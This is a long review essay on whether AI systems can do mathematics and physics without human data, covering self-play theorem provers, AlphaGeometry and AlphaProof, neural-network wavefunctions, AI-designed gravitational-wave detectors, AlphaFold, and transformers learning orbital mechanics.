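| Ax2 | $D \to (E \to D)$; $\;F \to (G \to F)$; $\;(A \to (B \to C)) \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C))$ |
| MP | $D \to (E \to D)$; $\;(A \to B) \to (A \to A)$ |
| MP | $A \to A$ |

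In the first MP, $F \to (G \to F)$ has to match $A \to (B \to C)$, which it does if $F$ and $C$ are both $A$ and $G$ is $B$. The rest of Ax2 then becomes $(A \to B) \to (A \to A)$. In the second MP, $D \to (E \to D)$ has to match $A \to B$, which it does if $D$ is $A$ and $B$ is $E \to A$. This leaves $A \to A$.

A network with random starting weights learns to choose the actions. It receives a goal and the current stack, and each attempt lasts at most seven actions. Suppose the goal is $A \to (\neg A \to B)$ and the network happens to choose the five actions above. The attempt fails, but the actions correctly prove $A \to A$. The program therefore trains the network to choose those actions when $A \to A$ is the goal, and adds $A \to A$ to the list from which it draws future goals. Choosing actions at random produces the first goals, so no person has to supply any.

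After 25 rounds of this, the program picks lemmas. It first drops any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, $(A \to B) \to (A \to B)$ goes, because it is $A \to A$ with $A \to B$ substituted for $A$. It then ranks the rest by how reliably the network can prove them again. If a theorem was the goal $n$ times and the network proved it $m$ times, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

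and the theorems with the lowest estimates become lemmas. A theorem that failed in its only trial gets 1/3. One that failed 20 times out of 20 gets 1/22, so it ranks well ahead, although the raw success rate is zero for both. The idea is to save results that the program once reached but can't reliably reach again.

Each lemma becomes a new action that puts the theorem on the stack, and a new network learns to use the larger set of actions. Ota and colleagues ran six generations, which added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 lemmas, 38 in all. Lemmas let a short proof stand for a much longer one. Seven actions can combine at most four formulas, using MP three times. If all four are lemmas with seven-action proofs, the full proof has 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 actions. By the sixth generation, a seven-action proof could in principle stand for one with 8,191 actions.

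The program found tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of a set of 30 problems from Kleene's textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 7 of the 30 in the same system. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the program had six generations of search. Ota and colleagues don't claim that the program is the better prover, and a two-problem difference under these conditions doesn't show that it is.

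Ota and colleagues also tested whether the lemmas help a different reasoner. When they put them in the prompt, success rates rose for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 at every reasoning setting. GPT-5 at its highest setting proved at least three formulas that it had failed to prove without the lemmas. One was $A \to (\neg A \to B)$, and its proof used two lemmas. The first, $\neg A \to (A \to B)$, is the familiar principle that anything follows from a contradiction. The second is Ax2 with a condition added that looks superfluous. Where Ax2 lets you conclude some formula $X$, this lemma gives only $D \to X$, where $D$ can be any formula. Few people would have thought to write this lemma down, but a program without human habits found it, and it was useful here. The actions Ax1, Thm1, Thm2, MP, Ax2, MP, MP prove the goal, where Thm1 and Thm2 are the two lemmas in that order.

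Still, propositional logic is the easiest place to try this. A truth table shows whether any formula in it is valid by checking every combination of true and false, and $A \to (\neg A \to B)$ has only four. The only difficulty is assembling a proof from such small pieces. Ota and colleagues have not yet tried richer systems such as set theory, where no procedure can settle every question.

### When self-play keeps growing, and why it drifts

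Both programs depend on each batch of proved theorems helping them prove more. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) derived conditions that guarantee this. They treat all theorems as points in an infinite network. Two theorems can be neighbors only if every prover of the type they study has nearly the same chance of proving either one.

The training loop starts with some theorems whose proofs are known. A prover trains on them until it can prove nearly all of them with probability at least $p$. A second program, the conjecturer, then takes a random step from each theorem to one of its neighbors. Chen and Li assume that the prover's chances of proving neighboring theorems differ by at most $p/2$, so it can prove most of the new theorems with probability at least $p/2$, and repeated attempts will find proofs. The prover then trains on these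 proofs, and the loop repeats.

The number of theorems that the prover can prove grows exponentially if the network is well connected. Take any finite set of theorems and count the links of each one. At least a fixed share of them, $1/\kappa$, must lead out of the set. The guaranteed minimum then grows each round by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of its training theorems that the prover fails to master. If the network branches like a tree and every theorem has four neighbors, $\kappa$ is 2. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the factor is about 1.18, and the minimum doubles roughly every four rounds. If $\epsilon$ exceeds 12.5%, the guarantee disappears. It also fails if the theorems form a chain, like 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on, because only the end of the chain leads anywhere new.

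No one knows whether real mathematics is connected like this. The proof also assumes that a program can list a theorem's neighbors and that each step between them is small, which is doubtful for theorems that needed a new idea.

Even exponential growth could consist of ever longer sums. Chen and Li mention MINIMO's padded conjectures and STP, a self-play prover that starts from a pretrained language model. STP's developers had to filter out inelegant conjectures. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP also tends to settle on a few topics even when it starts from varied ones.

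Chen and Li's network suggests a reason. Suppose theorems come in clusters of 1,000 variations on one idea, and each theorem is linked to every other theorem in its cluster but to only five outside it. A random step leaves the cluster about once in 200 tries, so the conjecturer produces many variations before it reaches a new idea. The two propose preferring neighbors from which further random steps would lead to different places. In this example, the improved conjecturer would leave the cluster on about five steps out of six. Chen and Li proved that this helps in one idealized type of clustered network and think it plausible that it helps in others.

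### Does choosing good theorems require people?

An agent that works without people needs some way to recognize valuable theorems, because even a varied collection can be worthless. The most developed proposal is compression. For example, writing a million takes seven digits in place notation but a million strokes in tally marks. *Compression is all you need* (2026) describes human mathematics as the small part of all possible formal deductions that people can compress in this way, by building definitions and theorems on top of earlier ones. In one such model, *Flood and Harvest* (2026) finds that only a tiny fraction of formal statements is valuable, so listing every true statement would be a very poor way to find good ones.

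*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) proposes that a new theorem is useful largely to the extent that it helps compress the set of all provable statements. No program can calculate this exactly, but one could estimate it by testing how well a learner that knows the theorem predicts which other statements are provable, before trying to prove them. The cruder rule that Ota and colleagues use to pick lemmas is similar because it shortens proofs that would otherwise be hard to find again.

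*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that agents a billion times faster than us would still have to follow compressible paths, because they couldn't handle a proof with $10^{100}$ steps either. If that is right, some mathematical taste comes from limits that every reasoner has, and so belongs to the "human-independent core" of good judgment that Shah asked about.

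Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested how much of mathematicians' taste a program can calculate, using Mathlib, Lean's main library, where contributors mark the main results of each file. A simple formula based on features such as the length of a theorem's statement and proof ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same field 78% of the time. For theorems that people had named or put on lists of important results, the figure was 83%. Counting how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the ranking, so a program could rank a theorem as soon as it had a proof.

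The formula gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements and relied on a deep chain of earlier results from several fields. This would count against MINIMO's last group theory conjecture, which has a long statement and a shallow proof. The preferences weren't specific to one community. On a list of 100 famous theorems, weights learned from Mathlib did almost as well in another library, Metamath, as weights learned from Metamath itself (77% against 78%).

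But Gangloff's experiment still depends on human judgment. The formula's weights were based on human choices, and some of its features came from language models trained on human text. People had also considered every theorem in Mathlib worth writing down, so the formula was picking the best from a set that was already good. Gangloff also tested it on a task closer to MINIMO's, which was to tell a real theorem from close but dull variants without clues from the surrounding text. It was right 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing.

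Definitions may be even harder. It was difficult to infer which ones mathematicians considered important from their form, and easier from their later use. An agent could observe how a definition is used in its own library, but only after building on that definition for a while.

An AI could also learn the criterion for what is interesting. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and improve programs that score how interesting a mathematical object is. These programs led to better discoveries in elementary number theory than fixed scoring rules did. However, using a language model trained on human text reintroduces human taste.

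### Olympiad problems, with two kinds of human help

Two DeepMind systems have reached a much higher level than MINIMO, with very different kinds of human help. AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the system's language model from random weights on 100 million theorems and proofs generated by a program.

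To make the proofs that AlphaGeometry's model learns from, a program draws a random figure, and a deduction engine works out everything that follows from it. The program then picks one of the conclusions and traces back which facts it depended on. Sometimes the proof needs a point that isn't in the conclusion. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side. About 9 million of the proofs involved such extra points, and the model learned from them which points to add. On a new problem, the engine does the deduction. If it can't reach a proof, the model adds a point and the engine tries again.

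AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to an average gold medalist. The best earlier program solved 10. AlphaGeometry also satisfies the strict reading of "without human-derived signals", since its model was trained on no human prose, problems or solutions. But people designed the deduction engine, which solved 14 of the 30 by itself. They also wrote the list of constructions for drawing random figures, including centers of triangles that geometers had found useful. Trinh and colleagues credit these constructions for the program's rediscovery of some well-known theorems. The system's design therefore included much of what geometers had learned. The approach also depends on an engine that can quickly deduce nearly everything from a figure, and most areas of mathematics have no such engine.

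AlphaProof covers more of mathematics but relies much more on human text. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. A language model translated about a million human problems into Lean, with many versions of each, to produce 80 million formal statements for practice. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practice proving or disproving them. AlphaProof learned by trial and error, as AlphaZero does, only after these steps, with Lean checking its proofs.

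AlphaProof's best version solved 58% of past IMO problems outside geometry. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the contest's hardest, though experts had to translate the problems into Lean and each solution took two to three days of computing. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof does not meet even the loose reading of "without learning from humans", which rules out human demonstrations after pretraining, because a tenth of each training batch throughout reinforcement learning came from human proofs. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining "an essential foundation" for what followed. They also say that giving an AI mathematical taste remains an open question.

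Programs that began with only axioms are far behind systems built on human text. They can prove textbook exercises in logic and a few beginner theorems in arithmetic, whereas the text-based systems solve olympiad problems, and in 2026 one of them disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. AlphaGeometry lies in between, because it used no human text but relied on a great deal of human design.

Part of the gap is due to computing power. AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took about 80,000 days of work by a specialized AI chip. MINIMO tried 1,000 conjectures per subject, and Ota and colleagues' program took at most 8.6 million actions across all six generations. AlphaZero played more games of chess in two hours than that program took actions. These experiments are too small to show where the method would stop improving.

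More computing won't be enough, though, because every lemma adds another option at each step. Ota and colleagues' program ended with 42 actions to choose from, while Mathlib contains hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems. A program that built a library that large by itself would also have to learn which few entries matter for a given problem. In earlier systems, that skill came from hand-written rules or human proofs.

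## When known equations or measurements do the teaching, how far does AI get?

Physicists often know exactly which equation governs a system but can't solve it. In some of these cases, they can use the equation to score any proposed solution, much as a proof checker tests a proof. A network can then learn by improving its score, without seeing a solved example.

### A score from the Schrödinger equation

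The best-developed case is the behavior of electrons in atoms and molecules. A wavefunction, $\psi$, gives a number for every arrangement of the electrons, and the square of that number gives the relative probability of finding them in that arrangement. The wavefunction with the lowest energy, called the ground state, determines how strongly atoms bind and whether a material conducts electricity. It solves the Schrödinger equation, but nobody can write the solution down except in the simplest cases.

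Anyone can calculate the energy of a guess, however:

$$E[\psi] = \frac{\int \psi^{*}\,\hat{H}\,\psi\; dX}{\int |\psi|^2\, dX} \;\geq\; E_0$$

Here $X$ stands for the positions of all the electrons, $E_0$ is the true ground-state energy, and $\hat{H}$, the Hamiltonian, adds up the energy of motion and the electrical attractions and repulsions. The inequality is called the variational principle. It holds because any valid guess is a mixture of the exact states, so its energy is a weighted average of theirs and can't be lower than the lowest, $E_0$. If one guess has a lower energy than another, it is therefore closer to $E_0$, even if nobody knows what $E_0$ is.

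Hydrogen has only one electron and makes a good example. Take the guess $\psi = e^{-\alpha r}$, where $r$ is the distance from the nucleus in units of the Bohr radius and $\alpha$ is an adjustable number. In hartrees, the usual unit of energy for atoms, the energy at a single point is

$$E_L(r) = -\frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\alpha - 1}{r}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, this "local energy" is −0.52 at $r = 1$ and −0.42 at $r = 2$, and its average over all the places where the electron might be is −0.48. If $\alpha$ is 1, the local energy is −0.5 everywhere, which is the exact answer. The true average can't be below −0.5, but an estimate from a small sample can fall below it by chance. The variation from point to point also helps in judging a guess, because it vanishes when the guess is exact.

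Pfau, Spencer and colleagues (2019), in *Ab-Initio Solution of the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation with Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the simple formula with a neural network called FermiNet. Training repeats three steps:

1. A random walk picks 4,096 arrangements of the electrons, visiting each arrangement in proportion to $\psi^2$.
2. The program calculates the local energy of each one.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make $\psi$ larger where the local energy is below average and smaller where it is above.

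As in self-play, the network generates its own training data. People supply the Hamiltonian and the positions and charges of the nuclei. They also build in the rule that $\psi$ must change sign when two identical electrons trade places. Without this rule, the network could reach an impossibly low energy by putting all the electrons in the same low-energy state. Pfau and colleagues also first trained FermiNet for 1,000 rounds to match a standard approximation that takes little compute, which made later training more stable and saved time.

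### How accurate the networks are

The usual standard of comparison is the CCSD(T) method, which, according to *Toward Predictive Hydride Bond Energetics with Neural-Network Wavefunctions* (2026), is widely regarded as the gold standard for chemical reaction energies. The usual target is chemical accuracy, an error below 1 kcal/mol (about 0.0016 hartrees).

FermiNet met this target for every atom from lithium to neon. It also worked for four hydrogen atoms arranged in a rectangle, where coupled-cluster methods, the family that includes CCSD(T), fail badly. The energy is highest when the rectangle is a square, but coupled-cluster methods predict a minimum there. FermiNet's results matched the exact calculation. FermiNet did worse on larger molecules. For bicyclobutane, which has 30 electrons, it gave an energy about 20 kcal/mol above the best CCSD(T) estimate.

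Later networks have done much better. The table gives errors in kcal/mol:

| Problem | Neural wavefunction | CCSD(T) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the nitrogen molecule (Pfau and colleagues) | 2.2 | 0.1 | Accepted exact value |
| Energy gaps in five hydrocarbons (Scherbela and colleagues) | 1.1 | 2.9 | Experiment |
| Where a proton attaches to an iron–sulfur compound (Scherbela and colleagues) | 0.8 | 1.5 | A composite of several conventional calculations |

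The last two rows come from *Accurate Ab-initio Neural-network Solutions to Large-Scale Electronic Structure Problems* (Scherbela, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The iron–sulfur calculation involved 180 electrons, the most anyone had treated with a neural wavefunction at the time. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers made each electron's part of the network depend only on nearby electrons.

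Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, found that larger networks reliably give more accurate energies. For benzene, the error fell in proportion to $N^{-0.52}$, where $N$ is the number of adjustable weights, so halving it takes a network almost four times as large. The improvement also depended on a new training method, as *Position: The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) points out. Jiang and colleagues' most accurate energies, with errors under a quarter of a kcal/mol, come from extrapolating to a perfect wavefunction, so they lose the guarantee of never falling below the true energy.

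Their method is most useful where measurements are poor. Cyclobutadiene is a ring of four carbon atoms that can switch between two rectangular shapes by passing through a square. Experiments had put the energy barrier between 1.6 and 10 kcal/mol, and theorists' estimates ranged from 3 to 20. Jiang and colleagues calculated 9.2, and the best results from two quite different conventional methods agree to within 0.3.

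These networks had to be trained from scratch for each molecule. Foster, Schätzle and colleagues (2025), in *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions that accurately describes chemical bond breaking*, trained a single network, Orbformer, on about 22,000 molecular structures, using only the energy as a score. After further training on a new molecule, it reached chemical accuracy with about a hundredth of the computation needed by the best earlier networks that treat one structure at a time. Orbformer also learned that each carbon atom has exactly two tightly bound "core" orbitals, a textbook fact that nobody had built in. For the hardest tests, on breaking bonds, no experiments were detailed enough, so the reference energies came from other neural wavefunctions that take more computation. Orbformer and these references could share an error, although conventional methods confirmed the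 energies at the ends of each reaction. Networks are also getting smaller. *NucleoNet* (October 2026) reports energies comparable to FermiNet's for eight small molecules with only 100,000 to 130,000 weights.

Networks trained this way can also find states of matter that people did not expect. Smith, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Discovery of Paired Wigner Crystals in Artificial Graphene*, studied electrons in a honeycomb pattern with one electron for every four low-energy sites. The best conventional method predicted that each electron would spread over two neighboring sites. The network instead found electrons in pairs, each pair spread around a ring of six sites, even though electrons repel each other and the model includes no attraction between them. An independent calculation using the network's solution gave a lower energy than the conventional answer. By the variational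 principle, this makes the paired state a better answer, though another state could have an even lower energy. No one has yet observed the pairs in a laboratory.

In *First-Principles AI finds crystallization of fractional quantum Hall liquids*, Abouelkomsan and Fu (2026) trained a network on electrons in a strong magnetic field. Theorists had used one type of formula for liquid states and another for crystals, but a single network found both, without any hint that either existed. However, the network output only a wavefunction. They recognized the liquid and the crystal by calculating how the electrons' positions were correlated, and they knew to do this because people had studied such states for decades.

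### Detectors no one had thought of

Researchers can also use an equation to score a design. The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, by comparing laser beams that travel along two four-kilometer arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, journal version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for better detector layouts.

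The number of possible layouts is enormous, and a program can't move gradually from one to another if it has to add or remove whole mirrors. Krenn and colleagues therefore started with a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror perfectly transparent is the same as removing it, so the program could change the layout gradually by adjusting transparency. It varied up to several hundred parameters, including laser power, the transparency and mass of the mirrors, and the distances between them. A simulator calculated each design's noise at 100 frequencies. The score rewarded low noise and penalized designs that put too much light on any component. Urania improved a thousand designs in parallel, repeatedly removing parts that made no difference, and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

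The comparison with human designs was fair because Krenn and colleagues had a program optimize more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, for each target. Urania's advantage therefore had to come from the layout rather than better tuning. It found 50 designs that beat this baseline. The best were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive at their best frequency, depending on the type of event they were meant to detect. For the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the average gain was a factor of 4.1. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should record about 69 times as many events.

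People then had to figure out why the designs were good. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, that the early results were "just a mess" and that it took months to understand one of them. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometer ring before the detector, probably using a way to reduce quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its builders had known this. That is much less than the simulated gains, which are for detectors that no one has built.

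Urania also found designs that scored well but would make poor detectors. When the simulator checked fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced designs that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and useless between them. The main search also left out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. Some of the simplified designs relied on very short cavities between light mirrors and had far too much thermal noise, so Krenn and colleagues raised the minimum length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized again. Caltech Experimental Gravity, in *Generative Optical Design*, lists other effects missing from the simulator and says that adding them may change which designs are best. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes training a network to stand in for the slow simulator. This saves a great deal of computing, but a search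 can also exploit the network's errors.

Some designs found this way do work. A related program designed an experiment to entangle two particles of light that had never met, meaning to link their quantum states. The layout looked nothing like the one physicists had used since the 1990s, and Krenn at first thought it must be wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, a team in China built it in 2024 and it worked as intended.

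### AlphaFold and measured answers

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. In principle the Schrödinger equation determines the shape, but a chain of 100 amino acids has nearly 6,000 electrons, about 33 times as many as the iron–sulfur compound. Jiang and colleagues found that the computation their method needs grows as the number of electrons to the power 5.2. At that rate, the protein would need about 80 million times as much computation as the iron–sulfur compound to find the energy of just one of its possible shapes.

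AlphaFold learned from measurements instead. In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, its typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's was 2.8 ångströms.

Two kinds of data made this possible. One is the amino acid sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close in space. People chose which organisms to sequence, but the sequences are records of nature rather than of human opinions about folding.

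The other kind is known structures, which took much more human work. Researchers had deposited roughly 170,000 of them in a public database since 1971. They chose proteins that interested them and that they could crystallize, so the collection is far from a random sample. An X-ray measurement gives a pattern of spots, from which a researcher, with a lot of help from software, works out an arrangement of atoms that fits. A mistake would usually show up as a poor fit to the spots. The database contains the resulting structures but not the reasoning behind them, so AlphaFold learned a great deal from people's work but very little about how people think.

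AlphaFold's developers also had an early version predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, then trained the final network partly on the confident predictions. This improved accuracy, but it could only build on what the early version had learned from measured structures. AlphaFold has no equivalent of the energy FermiNet uses to judge its answers, so someone has to measure the protein to find out whether a new prediction is right.

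### Is any of this reasoning?

AlphaFold was Shah's example of superhuman science without humans, but whether it counts as even a small piece of general scientific reasoning is disputed.

One reason to doubt that AlphaFold learned the physics of folding is that its accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related protein sequences. A protein in a cell folds without any information about related proteins, so a system that had worked out the physics shouldn't need it either. But James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that AlphaFold can identify the best of several candidate structures for a protein without any related sequences. They concluded that it had learned something like the physical energy of a fold, and needed related sequences mainly to find where to start searching. If they are right, AlphaFold learned some physics from examples.

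But a system that understands one kind of object well can't necessarily investigate a new one. AlphaFold can't determine whether a protein's shape is the wrong thing to study, and Urania can't evaluate whether a gravitational-wave detector should use lasers at all. Orbformer is the most general of these systems, since it applies what it learned from one molecule to the next, but it still answers only one type of question. In every case, people chose the problem, wrote down the equation or collected the data, and interpreted the result. An AI would need general reasoning to do those tasks itself.

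A defender of narrow tools could reply that much of science is the work these systems already do. If a program can calculate any molecule's energy and design any instrument, the remaining choices might be few enough for people to make. This is a reasonable hope for engineering, where the goal is usually clear. Such programs would be powerful tools for physics, but Garrabrant asked about an AI that does physics by itself.

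### Where the automatic checkers run out

Krenn and colleagues say their approach can succeed wherever there is a huge space of possibilities, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Physics has many such problems, and some that fail these conditions completely:

| Question | How to check an answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| What is this molecule's ground state? | Calculate the energy | Effects left out of the Hamiltonian |
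| Does this formula solve a given equation? | Substitute it into the equation | Whether the equation describes the real world |
| Which detector design is most sensitive? | Run a simulator | Sources of noise that nobody programmed |
| What shape is this protein? | Measure it | Shapes it takes only under other conditions |
| Which of two theories is right? | Find a case where they disagree and measure it | Any theory that nobody has thought of |

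Even the variational principle guarantees a result only for the Hamiltonian that people wrote down. FermiNet's Hamiltonian leaves out relativity, so Pfau and colleagues had to compare some of its results with experimental values that other researchers had adjusted to remove the estimated effects of relativity. Smith and colleagues' model represents a two-layer material as a single layer of charges in a smooth, repeating potential. Better training brings a network closer to the exact solution of the simplified problem, but that solution may not be right for the real material.

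The history of astronomy shows how hard it can be to notice that an equation is wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and observers found Neptune almost exactly there. He later tried to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the discrepancy arises because Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong.

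Suppose an AI had trained in a simulator that used Newton's laws and was scored on how well it matched the observed orbits. It would have found Neptune, but also Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist, with a mass and orbit chosen to fit Mercury's motion, and it would have scored very well. It could not have found general relativity, because no setting of the simulator corresponds to it. Letting the AI change the laws as well would make the right answer possible, but someone would have to decide how heavily to penalize a new law compared with a new planet. A scoring rule that heavily penalized new laws would have favored Vulcan, and the success with Neptune would have seemed to confirm the rule.

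## Can an AI find the laws of physics from raw observations?

FermiNet and Urania started from equations that people had written. A more independent AI would have to find the equations itself from measurements alone.

Predicting measurements well is not the same as finding a law. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict planets' positions very accurately. But an ellipse says nothing about how a stone falls or why there are tides. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation covers all of these:

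$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, this law also explains Kepler's elliptical orbits. Someone who knows it can solve problems very different from the ones that led to it.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also discover Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer started from random weights and received no masses, forces or text.

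The transformer predicted planets' positions very accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data. Compared with guessing that the planet stays put, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

To test whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalized on 100 small new tasks. In each task, the model had to predict a number that depended in a simple way on the planet's state (its relative position, its relative velocity and the masses involved). After further training on 100 examples, a model that relied on the state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for nearly identical states.

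They also trained the model to predict the force itself. For planets in our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used a separate program to find a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including

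$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Three of the five don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb that work for particular tasks rather than a single law.

A very simple method, which predicts from the two most similar known cases, passed the test when given the true masses, positions and velocities. The same formula search then recovered Newton's law all five times.

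That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which can't be worked out from the orbit if the planet is much lighter than its star. Such a planet follows the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying the true force at two points on every test orbit. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. Its predictions implied that $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

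An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. The board it produced was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. A network may similarly be able to predict orbits without learning Newton's law.

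Language models trained on plenty of physics didn't solve the problem either. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 an orbit with 450 positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

### Three assumptions that changed the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that three changes to the transformer's design were enough for it to represent forces.

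The first change Liu and colleagues made was to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points start out similar. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this map of space from data. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned the map badly. A circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. Without a good map, a network can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

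This also worsened the buildup of small errors over a whole orbit, which the network forecasts by using each prediction as input for the next. The simulated planets often crashed into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

With both changes, the network predicted orbits well, but it still did so by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a simple linear formula could recover various quantities from the network's internal activity, where a score of 1 is perfect. When the network could use the last 100 positions, the score was 0.998 for the size and shape of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. When they cut the window to the last two positions, the score fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse and rose to 0.999 for the force.

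Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then for short steps

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept going in a straight line, and the last term adds the pull of gravity. Suppose a planet circles a sun at the origin, and moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a step of 0.2 time units. If it kept going in a straight line, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). In Liu and colleagues' units, gravity at this distance has strength 1, so it pulls the planet $1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.04$ toward the sun. The planet ends up at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions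 has little data for fitting an ellipse, and calculating the pull is an easy alternative.

The network with the long window predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, selecting for predictive accuracy would have favored fitting ellipses over learning Newton's laws.

Liu and colleagues only partly answer Vafa and colleagues. All the orbits were around a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also looked for forces inside the network, which is an easier test than having the network use them on a new task. As they acknowledge, this method finds only what people already know to look for, and the network doesn't output an equation.

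Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) did test new tasks in a follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained several transformers on orbits, gave each one 25 true forces per orbit and had it predict the force at 424 other points. They scored the direction of the predicted force from −1 (exactly backward) to 1 (exactly right). An ordinary transformer averaged 0.34 and the best version averaged 0.54. When the star's mass doubled, the best version still scored 0.41 without further training. But the correct direction is always straight toward the star, so a score of 0.54 is far from showing that the model knows the law. The scores also come from only one training run per version.

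### Did people put the physics in by hand?

Liu and colleagues describe their three assumptions as simple and general, which seems right for the first two. Nearby points usually behave similarly in weather, sound and biology too, and any forecaster benefits from being able to recover from its own errors. Neither assumption contains much information about gravity.

The window of two positions is harder to defend as a general principle. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two. If the true law had involved three earlier positions, a window of two would have hidden it. Some real systems do depend on a longer past, such as a piece of iron, whose magnetization depends on the fields it has been in before. A program that tried several windows and kept the one with the best forecasts wouldn't have chosen the short one either, because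 longer windows gave better forecasts. Picking one length out of 100 takes less than seven bits of information, but here that information came from the researchers' knowledge of Newton's laws.

This doesn't disqualify the result, because even the strict reading of "without human-derived signals" allows people to design the system. But it makes the experiment weak evidence that a network could find an unknown law, since nobody would know which window to choose.

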